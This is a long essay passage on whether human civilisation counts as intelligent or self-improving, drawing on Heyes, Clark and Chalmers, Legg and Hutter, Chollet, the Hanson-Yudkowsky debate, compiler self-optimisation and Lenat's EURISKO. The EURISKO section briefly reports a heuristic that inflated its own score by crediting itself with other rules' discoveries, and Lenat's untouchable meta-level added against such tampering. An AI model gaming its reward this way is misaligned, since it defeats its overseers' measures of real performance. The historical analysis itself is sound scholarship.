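If imitation is learned, newborns shouldn't be able to do it. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) showed 106 babies a series of gestures four times in their first nine weeks. The babies stuck out their tongues about as often after seeing other gestures as after seeing someone stick out their tongue, which fits Heyes's account. Andrew Meltzoff, whose experiments in the 1970s had made newborn imitation famous, reanalysed the results with colleagues and argued that the babies had imitated.

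Critics object that almost all children in every society come to imitate and to understand other minds at roughly similar ages, as one would expect if genes built the mechanisms. Heyes can answer that almost all children also have adults who copy them and talk to them about what people think and want. The two explanations predict different results for people who lacked that experience. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf people in Nicaragua who created a new sign language. The first group to use it had few signs for thinking and knowing. As adults, they were worse than younger signers at predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would do, and they improved after learning more of those signs.

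That finding is hard to explain if the ability to understand false beliefs simply matures, although the signers may have had the concept and lacked practice in applying it. Heyes's case is strong for reading, plausible for imitation and most disputed for language. On her view, the children who outdid apes at learning from others may have picked up that skill from the adults around them.

If Heyes is right, culture supplies techniques like the mental abacus and also part of the equipment for learning them. But people in every known society imitate and talk, so most of these gadgets must be very old. Of the ones she argues for, reading is the clearest example from the last ten thousand years.

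### Otto's notebook

Heyes treats the mind as contained within the skull. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that it can extend beyond it. They describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and sets off too.

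Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. The information plays the same part in guiding what each of them does. Their general principle is that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking. They restrict this to aids that are always at hand, easy to consult and automatically trusted, which excludes a book in a distant library.

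On this view, part of what people do with tools belongs to their own minds. Suppose two people multiply 26 by 17. One holds the four partial products, 42, 140, 60 and 200, in her head while she adds them, and the other writes them down. If the written figures do the same job, then taking away the second person's paper is more like interfering with her memory than like taking a wrench from a mechanic.

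Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. Otto's notebook affects what he thinks, but so does the weather, which isn't part of his mind. They add that the notebook doesn't work like human memory. People remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, for example, whereas every line in a notebook is equally legible.

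Clark answers that the comparison was never about such details. We would still say that a Martian remembered things if its memory kept perfect records. This answers the point about lists but is less successful against the worry about connection, because someone still has to say which connections are close enough. The conditions of constant access and trust are also matters of degree. For some people, a phone meets them, but only while it has power.

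Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it makes him about as good at finding museums as Inga. It gives him back a store of facts without making him better at reasoning from them. Their argument counts some of what a person can do with tools as the person's own ability, but it doesn't increase what the person and the tools can do together.

### Literacy as an enhancement

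Philosophers who debate drugs and implants for improving the mind have often appealed to the history of thinking tools. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg define enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving internal or external systems for processing information. They count education, memory techniques and computers as conventional enhancements, alongside newer ones such as drugs and brain implants. *Cognitive enhancement and education*, a paper by Allen Buchanan, also counts literacy, numeracy, computers and the practices of science as enhancements. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, reposted as *Cognitive Enhancement* (2012), Buchanan said that an alien observer would notice how keen humans are to improve their capacities and how good they are at it.

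The purpose of this classification is mainly ethical. Someone who thinks improving the mind is unnatural or unfair has to explain why schools are acceptable. A common answer is that a teacher works through the pupil's understanding, while a drug acts directly on the brain. Neil Levy, in *St Cross Seminar cognitive enhancement defending parity principle*, replies that we can't use this distinction to decide which interventions should worry us, because indirect interventions currently threaten people's autonomy more often and more deeply than direct ones.

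Buchanan holds that how an improvement reaches a person doesn't decide whether it improves her mind. If he is right, literacy can be an improvement to the mind, and not just a possession, even though it is learned in a classroom. The evidence from schooling and brain scans supports him on this.

But Chiang could accept the definition and still deny that anyone had become smarter. The definition includes external systems, so it covers a pocket calculator as well as a trained memory. It also covers even narrow improvements, so the mental abacus would qualify even though it did not make the children better at pattern puzzles. Whether to call those children more intelligent still depends on whether "intelligent" refers to native capacity, *g* or developed ability as a whole.

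Practical Ethics suggests that cultural learning may already have given humanity one "singularity", in which each improvement made others possible, and that enhancement drugs might start a second. A second singularity would require the drugs to make people better at finding enhancements. Bostrom and Sandberg's definition does not require this, and would apply equally to a notation that helps mathematicians invent better notations and to a pill that helps them stay awake.

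## Whether a civilisation's knowledge is a form of intelligence

How much human intelligence has grown in the past ten thousand years depends on the definition of intelligence. If it includes everything that people know or have written down, it has grown enormously, regardless of any change in individual minds. If knowledge does not count as intelligence, people may have accumulated a great deal of knowledge without anyone becoming more intelligent.

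### Three definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common. They concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on its surroundings. Their formula adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

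intelligence = sum of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected score in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there are only two environments, with K at 3 and 5. A doctor working alone scores 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other, for a total of 0.8/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.103. With a medical library and colleagues to consult, her score in the harder environment rises to 0.9 and her total to about 0.128. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for giving simple environments more weight. The doctor's total would rise under any positive weights, though, because the library and colleagues raise her score in one environment without lowering it in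 the other.

Whether a library makes a doctor more intelligent depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the doctor, the library and her colleagues are part of her environment, and they make her work easier without making her more intelligent. If the agent is the whole hospital, the library is part of its memory and makes the hospital more intelligent.

Chollet would ask how the doctor came by her skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two people take up chess knowing nothing about it, and one needs 200 hours to become a good club player while the other needs 400, the first has learned more efficiently. In a much simplified form,

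intelligence ≈ skill gained at unfamiliar tasks ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

On Chollet's definition, skill is only the output of intelligence. When an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution into a program, he says, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that hold a written proof. He offers the definition as a useful tool for AI research and doesn't insist that it is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

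Psychologists since Raymond Cattell have distinguished fluid from crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is a flexible, largely innate ability to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and abilities a person has acquired. Humanity has obviously gained a great deal of crystallised intelligence. It is harder to say whether a civilisation has anything like fluid intelligence, but one could look at how it copes with new problems.

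In 1918 many researchers blamed influenza on a bacterium, and nobody isolated the human virus until 1933. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus, and by December regulators had authorised vaccines against it. By Legg and Hutter's definition, this would count in favour of the later civilisation, which achieved a goal that was out of reach a century earlier. Chollet's definition is more demanding, because a fair comparison would have to allow for the later researchers' head start. They had a century of virology to draw on and there were many more of them, and nobody knows how to measure that advantage.

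Some of the head start may count as intelligence. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world, which a fair test should control for, from strategies for learning, which he treats as part of intelligence. Randomised trials, which showed that the vaccines worked, are a strategy for learning that people had to invent. If such strategies count when a civilisation acquires them, civilisation has become more intelligent even by Chollet's definition. But he was writing about strategies that people are born with, and he concedes that the distinction is not sharp, because knowledge also makes learning easier.

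Legg and Hutter also consider speed. They point out that solving a problem over a very long time may take little intelligence, since a system could solve it by trying a vast number of solutions. So the fact that humanity eventually developed farming and metalworking is, alone, weak evidence of collective intelligence. The vaccines are better evidence, because people developed them within a year of encountering the problem.

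Chollet's definition is hard to reconcile with his earlier view. In the 2017 essay that MIRI quotes, he wrote that human intelligence is "largely externalized, contained not in our brain but in our civilization", and that our problem-solving abilities reside mainly in "external, collective tools". Two years later he put finished products of thought in the same category as ink and paper, and a civilisation's books and machines are mostly such products.

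He could reconcile the two by saying that the intelligence lies in what people do with the books and machines. The 2019 paper allows this reading. It suggests that markets, companies and science fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people refuse to call them intelligent only because they aren't human-like enough. It also says that pooling people over time, or giving them external resources, lets them solve a wider range of problems. But on this reading, a new book makes civilisation more intelligent only if it helps people learn something else.

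### A library, a nursery and a city

Three imaginary cases separate stored knowledge from the people who use it. The first is a complete library with no readers. The second is a group of newborns who have the library, and machines to feed and protect them, but no teachers. The third is a modern city full of experts who suddenly can't communicate by speech, writing or gesture.

| | Success in many environments | Efficiency in learning new skills | Crystallised ability |
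|---|---|---|---|
| Library without readers | None | None | None, since nobody has learned the contents |
| Newborns with the library | Very little | Normal for human babies | Almost none |
| City of isolated experts | High for each expert in her own field, low for the city | Normal for each expert working alone, low for the city | High in each expert |

Legg and Hutter discussed a 1921 definition of intelligence that included "knowledge possessed", and asked whether a library would then be intelligent. They answered that information must be usable for some purpose even to count as knowledge. A library pursues no goals, so it would score zero on their measure however many books it held. Ancient Egypt's inscriptions survived, but they were similarly useless as writing for about fourteen centuries because nobody could read hieroglyphs. Scholars eventually deciphered them with the help of the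 Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Greek.

The newborns would be worse off than those scholars, who already knew several languages. They might eventually invent a language, as the deaf Nicaraguans did, and their descendants might learn something from the illustrated books. But although the newborns would have the same native capacity as other children and access to all human knowledge, they would be able to do almost nothing with that knowledge for a long time.

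Chollet used a similar case to argue that intelligence depends on civilisation. He claimed in 2017 that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language later, though he admitted that the evidence was scarce. Yudkowsky replied that the visual part of the brain also fails to develop properly without light, yet nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. Brains were under no selection pressure to develop without other people, because other people were always there. His reply is sound for abilities that genes largely specify, which children may need company to develop. But it doesn't cover virology or long division, which the newborns would lack because nobody had taught them.

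The strongest case for intelligence at the level of the group is the city whose people can no longer work together. They have the same brains and memories as the day before, and the libraries are intact. A surgeon can still read and sew up her own cut, but she can't run an operating theatre. Nobody can design a microprocessor that needs one person's knowledge of architecture and another's of chips. The city has lost most of its ability to achieve goals without losing any native capacity or stored knowledge.

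### Intelligence in groups

If such a city worked extremely well, it would have what Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes this as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present-day mind or organisation across many general fields. He expects collectives to do best on problems that people can split into parts and solve separately. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the last ice age, and he suggests that this growth alone might make humanity now seem close to superintelligent by the standards of that time.

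Genewein and colleagues also compare machines with groups, reserving the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the standard would keep rising as human groups acquired better tools, and in the extreme case the experts could build a superintelligent machine and let it do the task.

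These writers assume that a group can have a general ability. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested this assumption in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* by testing groups much as psychologists test individuals. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18 per cent. In tests of individuals, the general intelligence factor typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent.

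Each group then played draughts against a computer. The group's *c* score correlated with its result at 0.52, while its members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which could have been chance. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results and ended with an architectural design problem. When people worked on this problem alone, their intelligence predicted how well they did, but members' average intelligence did not reliably predict how well a group did.

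Other features of the groups predicted *c* better. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, apparently in large part because the women were better at reading emotions. Woolley and colleagues suggested that a group's intelligence might be much easier to raise than a person's, for instance with better tools for working together.

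Later findings conflict. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' own IQs explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Taking turns and the number of women made no difference. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier results and argued that they gave little support for a general factor. For example, groups that didn't try would do badly at everything, which would make scores on different tasks correlate. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for *c*. How well people worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did.

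The pooled analysis is the largest body of evidence, though Woolley helped carry it out. Its results make it likely that some groups are generally better than others, but how much clever members contribute is still disputed. We can't use any of these studies to determine whether civilisation has become more intelligent. *c* describes differences between groups that exist at the same time, as *g* does for individuals, and a few people in a room for an afternoon are a poor model of billions who specialise and inherit one another's work.

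### An intelligence explosion or a technological one

Evans and colleagues describe the history of intelligence as the formation of larger and larger groups, and compare the steps to the major transitions in evolution, in which separate organisms came to form larger units. In their account, intelligence among primates increased with the size of social groups, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language then started cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that could plan further ahead than anyone who worked in them.

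Their claim that no earlier explosion was an upgrade to individual brains is too strong for the earliest steps. Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that one of the three, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, dates the human intelligence explosion to when people began to live together and cooperate, and that he thinks human brains began to grow as a result. If he is right, that explosion also improved individual brains. The claim is much safer for the period since writing began.

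Their example from that period is the Sumerian scribe, whom they consider less intelligent than his own accounting system. But his ignorance of the system's wider effects doesn't show that the system understood anything. Keeping track of grain also isn't success in a wide range of environments. Unlike the accounts, the scribe could have learned to fish or settle a quarrel. The example works better if the system includes the officials who read the accounts, sent grain where it was short and changed rules that failed. That larger group could learn, and it could do many things that no scribe could do alone.

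In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Chiang accepts that innovation is speeding up and that some people might call this an intelligence explosion. He thinks it is more accurate to call it a technological explosion that includes cognitive technologies, because the people who use them are no more intelligent than their ancestors. He is also wary of settling such questions by definition. He compares Good's argument to St Anselm's attempt to prove that God exists from a definition of God, because he thinks both depend largely on their opening definitions. Chollet similarly objects in AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days* that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

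Chiang's term avoids suggesting that people are now born more intelligent. It fits notation and computers well, but it fits the city of isolated experts less well, because those experts have lost the ability to work together, much of which depends on habits and institutions that few people would call technology. We can reasonably say that civilisation has become more intelligent if we mean that people working together can achieve more goals and solve unfamiliar problems faster. The knowledge they use is one cause of this improvement, but it isn't any form of intelligence when nobody is using it.

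### Whether civilisation is a self

A civilisation could be highly capable without being a single thing that improves itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. They define an agent as something with beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on its beliefs in pursuit of its goals. Even a simple robot that notices a fallen cylinder and sets it upright would qualify.

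List and Pettit use the example of a court with three judges to show that a group's beliefs can't be only a summary of its members' beliefs. Under the law, a person is liable if she had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did she break it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

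The majority view contradicts itself even though every judge is consistent. The court could avoid this by voting only on the contract and the breach, then drawing the conclusion that follows. Its view would then be that she is liable, and it would act on that view although two of its three judges think she isn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group can be an agent if it has procedures for keeping its beliefs and goals consistent, as companies and states often do. Evans and colleagues likewise say that a corporation or a state acts with a collective agency that no member fully controls.

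Humanity as a whole has no such procedure. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, in which people across the world acted rather like one agent. At the same time, the two countries were aiming missiles at each other. Both the vaccination campaign and the missiles added to what humanity could do, but no goal we could attribute to humanity explains both.

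One reply is that people aren't so unified either. Agüera y Arcas argues in *Ourselves*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera), that the brain is "a village" with no part in charge. The region that moves the eyes and the region that interprets what they see each predict the other, and neither controls the other. If a person can be a self without a central controller, the lack of a world government doesn't by itself disqualify a civilisation from being one.

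It doesn't follow that civilisation qualifies as an intelligence. Regions of a brain must coordinate to move the body they share, whereas countries can pursue opposite aims for decades. Yudkowsky's test in the MIRI reply doesn't depend on whether a system has a controller. He says it matters little whether the system consists of a hundred agents or one, provided that it seems from outside to pursue its goals coherently. A company or a state at war may pass this test for years at a time, but civilisation passes it only occasionally.

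Chiang's claim can still hold, because the "self" in "self-improvement" need not be an agent. In the purely structural sense that Genewein and colleagues use, a process improves itself if its output goes back into it and makes it work better. Chollet's 2017 essay gave the examples of robots that help to manufacture better robots and investments whose returns can be reinvested. Money can grow this way even though it has no goals. Civilisation easily meets the structural condition, since its discoveries go back into schools, laboratories and workshops.

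The steel industry also feeds its output back into its own production. Yudkowsky objects that if "self-improving" covers any positive feedback loop, it also covers a nuclear bomb, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split more atoms. The structural sense therefore needs some limit on what is fed back and what it changes, and that limit depends on how one defines recursion.

Judging whether a civilisation has improved itself also requires an outside standard. An agent can judge a change by its own goals, but the members of a civilisation may not share any. A better missile, for example, is an improvement to one country and a danger to another. For Chiang's purposes, the standard can be how much people are able to do, whether or not they ought to do it.

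The structural sense still requires something that lasts long enough to benefit from its own improvements. Sumer collapsed about four thousand years ago, and the people who gave Europe its numerals lived in India and the Islamic world. As Chiang points out, Newton was not the main beneficiary of calculus, because later mathematicians had far longer to use it and build on it. If civilisation is a self in any sense, it consists of a long succession of people who learned from one another, most of whom died before they could benefit from the improvements they had made.

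## What recursive self-improvement requires

If any feedback loop counts as self-improvement, civilisation qualifies, but so do the steel industry and a nuclear bomb. Writers who want "recursive self-improvement" to mean more than that add further conditions, though not all the same ones. Five conditions cover most of what they ask for:

- (a) What the system produces goes back into it and helps it to produce more.
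- (b) Its gains make it better at finding further gains, and not only better at its ordinary work.
- (c) It directs its own improvement.
- (d) No part of the improver is exempt from change. The improver is whatever part of the system finds and makes the improvements.
- (e) The loop sustains itself, because each improvement leads on average to at least one more of the same size.

These conditions are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, but a system can meet a later one without meeting an earlier one. For example, a bomb's chain reaction sustains itself without making the bomb better at anything.

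### Who asks for which condition

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints blog posts from 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly AI might improve. Hanson pointed out that many innovations give people something new that they can deliberately change, which then helps everything else grow. He asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the architecture of the mind. If Hanson is right, (a) and (b) are enough, and much of history is recursive.

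Condition (b) is the usual definition, which comes from Yudkowsky. In 2002 he had also drawn a stricter line between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, an unchanging improver works on a growing pool of material whose parts reinforce one another. One of his examples was human culture, in which unchanged brains work on growing knowledge. In a strongly self-improving process, the results also improve the improver. In a 2006 message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, he wrote that many of his opinions had changed since 2002, but he evidently kept this one, because he defended the same distinction against Hanson in 2008.

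Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, offers another set of definitions, with three levels that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. At the first level, software merely alters itself, as when a computer virus rewrites its code to avoid detection. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and always runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement makes the system better at improving. Yudkowsky uses "weak" differently, since he thought his weak process could speed up for thousands of years, and that culture had done so.

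*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks what improves in a large number of self-improving AI systems and what drives the improvement. It defines the improver as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. It stresses that a system can produce better and better successors while its improver stays the same, so rising performance isn't evidence for (b).

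A fairer test gives an old improver and a revised one the same starting system and resources. Liu and colleagues describe two such comparisons. In one, MetaRSI-v1 gained 7.2 points in its second round with a revised improver and 4.9 without the revision. After five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, though the gains shrank from round to round in both cases. In the other, an AI research agent replaced the fixed program that had been improving it. The two improvers finished with scores of about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show clearly that becoming better at research had made the agent better at improving research agents.

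Nobody can rerun the last five centuries with and without printing, so the evidence for culture has to be less direct.

### A compiler that runs on itself

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can carry out. An optimising compiler also rearranges the code to make it run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can optimise itself. Yudkowsky used this case to show that a program can improve itself without getting better at making further improvements.

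The first time the compiler runs on itself, it becomes faster. The second time, it produces the same output, only sooner, because optimising a program doesn't change what the program does. The compiler meets (a) because the improvement went back into it, but fails (b) because the improvement didn't help it find another.

Yudkowsky then considered a compiler with so many possible optimisations to try that it always runs out of time. Here speed does help, because a faster compiler can try more of them. Suppose the original version finds enough to make itself 20 per cent faster, and suppose (unrealistically, as he says) that more work always brings a proportionate gain.

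1. The first pass produces a compiler 20 per cent faster than the original.
2. That compiler does 1.2 times as much work in the same time, so it finds a gain of 1.2 × 20 = 24 per cent over the original.
3. The next finds 1.24 × 20 = 24.8 per cent.
4. The next finds 1.248 × 20 = 24.96 per cent.

The gain never passes 25 per cent. Each pass adds a fifth of what the previous one added, so the final speed, as a multiple of the original, is

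1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25

That fifth is the reproduction factor, k, which is the size of the further improvement that one unit of improvement brings about. For any k below 1, there is a short way to find the sum. Call it S, so that S = 1 + k + k² + …. Multiplying by k gives k + k² + k³ + …, which is the same series without the 1 at the start. Therefore S − kS = 1, and

S = 1/(1 − k)

When k is 0.2, this is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The table shows the total improvement for this and other values of k, starting with an improvement of one unit in round one.

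| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

If each improvement leads to another 0.9 times as large, the total gain levels off at ten times the first improvement. If the ratio is 1, every round adds the same amount forever, and if it is 1.1, each addition is a tenth larger than the last. The three totals are still fairly close after ten rounds, so someone with rough measurements of the early rounds could easily mistake a loop that will level off for one that will keep accelerating.

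Yudkowsky took k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of other atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until k was slightly above one. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, so it could grow about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes that Fermi let it run. At a k of 0.9994, each neutron would have led to about 1,700 in all, and the reaction would have faded.

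The speed of growth depends on how long a round takes as well as on k. Doubling at a k of 1.0006 takes about 1,155 rounds, so a round in Fermi's pile must have lasted about a tenth of a second. If a round took 25 years, as when parents teach their children, doubling at the same k would take almost 29,000 years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and thinks writers on self-improving AI have neglected it.

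Yudkowsky admits that the analogy is also loose because discoveries, unlike neutrons, are not all alike, and there is no obvious unit for counting them. One also cannot infer k from a record of steady progress. A compiler will keep getting faster if programmers add a new optimisation every month, even if none of these improvements ever leads to another.

### A program that rewrote its own rules

The compiler never changes its method of optimising, but *EURISKO* (1983), by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, describes a program that could change its methods. Lenat had earlier built AM, which used several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting mathematical ideas. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, reports that AM stalled, apparently because it couldn't find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat therefore designed his next program,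 EURISKO, to investigate heuristics themselves.

Lenat found it harder than he expected to produce useful new heuristics by changing existing ones. Small random changes to a heuristic almost always produced a useless one. He had to devise a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that a small change usually produced another heuristic that at least made sense.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament of a war game in which players designed fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. After 1,300 hours of simulated battles, EURISKO settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and won. In the process it formed a general rule that the best choice in this game is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. When the organisers changed the game for 1982, that rule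 helped it design a new winning fleet quickly. A gain from one problem made the next easier, as condition (b) requires.

EURISKO could also learn how to make rules. It once altered a successful heuristic by replacing an "and" with an "or", which made the rule seem relevant far more often but no more often useful. EURISKO deleted the altered rule and wrote several new ones, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of those it kept permanently was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

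Other changes EURISKO made to itself went badly. Lenat had stored its control procedure in a form that it could edit, but its edits always caused bugs. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score because it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. The rules could have tampered with any safeguard he wrote in the same way, so he added a small "meta-level" of code that they couldn't change. This gave EURISKO a protected level, a part of the improver that makes improvements but isn't changed by them.

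EURISKO also relied partly on human direction. Every morning, Lenat reviewed its results, removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He took 60 per cent of the credit for the tournament and gave the program 40 per cent. In mathematics, 500 hours of running produced about 200 interesting concepts, including 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory.

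Yudkowsky called EURISKO more recursive than human beings or natural selection, and concluded that it stalled because its improvements didn't lead to enough further improvements, meaning k was below 1. He thought it lacked insight, the kind of abstract understanding that makes a whole range of problems easier at once. Lenat thought it knew too little, and spent the following decades entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. The record fits both explanations, since a program with more knowledge or better insight might have found the mathematical heuristics that EURISKO missed.

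For four decades people had to rely largely on Lenat's own account of EURISKO. In November 2023 the programmer White_Flame described finding the code in a public archive of old Stanford files, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for running the program again, so others can now study where it stalls.

### Inventions and improvements in inventing

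Culture clearly meets condition (a), since people use what they know to produce more knowledge. Condition (b) is more specific because it requires inventions that help people invent, and most inventions solve a problem without doing that.

The heavy plough let medieval farmers work the clay soils of northern Europe, but it gave them no better way to design ploughs. It helped invention only indirectly, by feeding more people, some of whom had time to invent things. Yudkowsky says much the same about farming as a whole, though he doubts that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing was invented.

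One can separate the two effects by asking whether an invention would make the next discovery easier if the number of people and their free time stayed the same. Writing would, but the plough wouldn't. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes knowledge, such as how gravity works, from metaknowledge, which is knowledge about how to discover things.

| Invention | Early use | How it makes later discoveries easier | Was that the aim? |
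|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy plough | Turning clay soil | Only by feeding more people | No |
| Writing | Keeping accounts | Preserves results for people who never meet | No |
| Printing in Europe | Selling books and religious documents | Lets distant readers check the same tables and diagrams | Mostly not |
| Controlled experiment | Comparing remedies, testing ideas about nature | Separates a real cause from a coincidence | Yes |
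| Statistical design of experiments | Comparing crop treatments | Extracts more information from each trial | Yes |
| Universities | Training clergy, lawyers and doctors | Train specialists and, later, researchers | Not at first |

Printing helped astronomers partly by making errors easier to find. In 1563 the sixteen-year-old Tycho Brahe checked two sets of printed tables against the sky when Jupiter and Saturn passed close to each other. One set had the date wrong by about a month and the other by several days. Tycho spent much of his life making better observations, which Johannes Kepler later used to work out the shapes of the planets' orbits.

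The method of a controlled experiment can be more useful than its result. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different treatment, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The discovery about fruit helped against one disease, but comparing similar patients who receive different treatments works for almost any disease, and the same method can answer questions outside medicine.

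In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher, working at an English agricultural research station, argued for testing several treatments in one experiment. Suppose a farmer wants to test three fertilisers and sows eight plots, one for every combination of using or not using each. Each fertiliser is then present on four plots and absent from four. Testing each fertiliser separately, with the same number of plots in each comparison, would take four untreated plots and four more for each fertiliser, or sixteen in total. Fisher's design therefore yields the same information from half the land if the fertilisers don't affect one another. It can also be used to detect whether they do, which the separate tests cannot.

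This is the stronger kind of help that premise 4 of Chiang's argument might require, because the next discovery of the same size takes less work. Improvements in inventing can also help produce one another. Printing spread the mathematics that statistics depends on, and researchers now use statistics to compare teaching methods, including methods for teaching statistics. Culture therefore meets condition (b), at least in some periods and fields.

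These methods may not account for most of the growth in what people can do. Yudkowsky emphasises writing and specialisation, which he thinks farming made possible through trade, debt records and cities. Hanson replied that the economy started growing about a hundred times faster around the time farming began, and that writing is an implausible main cause. He thought specialisation was a more promising explanation, but still hard to see in the evidence.

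People also cannot repeat an improvement in how they invent the way a compiler repeats a pass. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could reuse Newton's route to calculus to get a calculus twice as powerful. Each new method has needed a different idea, so k for culture, if culture has one, is at best an average over very different events.

### How much of the improvement was deliberate

Condition (c) requires the system to direct its own improvement. Liu and colleagues separate the question of what directs improvement from the question of what improves, because people, test results or another AI system can each guide changes to the same component. The people who improve a civilisation are its own members, so culture meets the condition if direction from within is enough.

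The condition is harder to meet if the system must intend to improve its own ability to invent. For most of history, people seem to have rarely had this aim. Accountants in Mesopotamia developed writing to keep track of goods, and Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press as a business. Much improvement needed no plan, because learners copied whatever seemed to work.

Deliberate attempts to improve discovery in general became much more common from the seventeenth century. In 1620 Francis Bacon argued that the mind needs instruments as much as the hand does, and proposed a new method of inquiry to supply them. The founders of the Royal Society, which began meeting in London in 1660, took up his programme of organised experiment. The University of Berlin, founded in 1810, became a model for universities that expected their professors to do research as well as teach. But the people making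 these attempts belonged to a few institutions in a few countries, and no one directed the process for humanity as a whole.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart pursued recursive self-improvement more single-mindedly than almost anyone. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text on which the web was later based, to a thousand computer professionals. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson observes that the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He thinks most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

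Yudkowsky argued that this was because k was below 1. A computer might give its users a 10 per cent advantage at some problems, including some in computer design, but most of the work of advancing computers would remain. Hanson thought 10 per cent was far too low for modern office workers. Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant, because only gains used to make still better tools count towards k. On either account, Engelbart's team had a deliberate plan and a working loop but still depended on the rest of the world for most of its progress.

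### What the last two conditions demand

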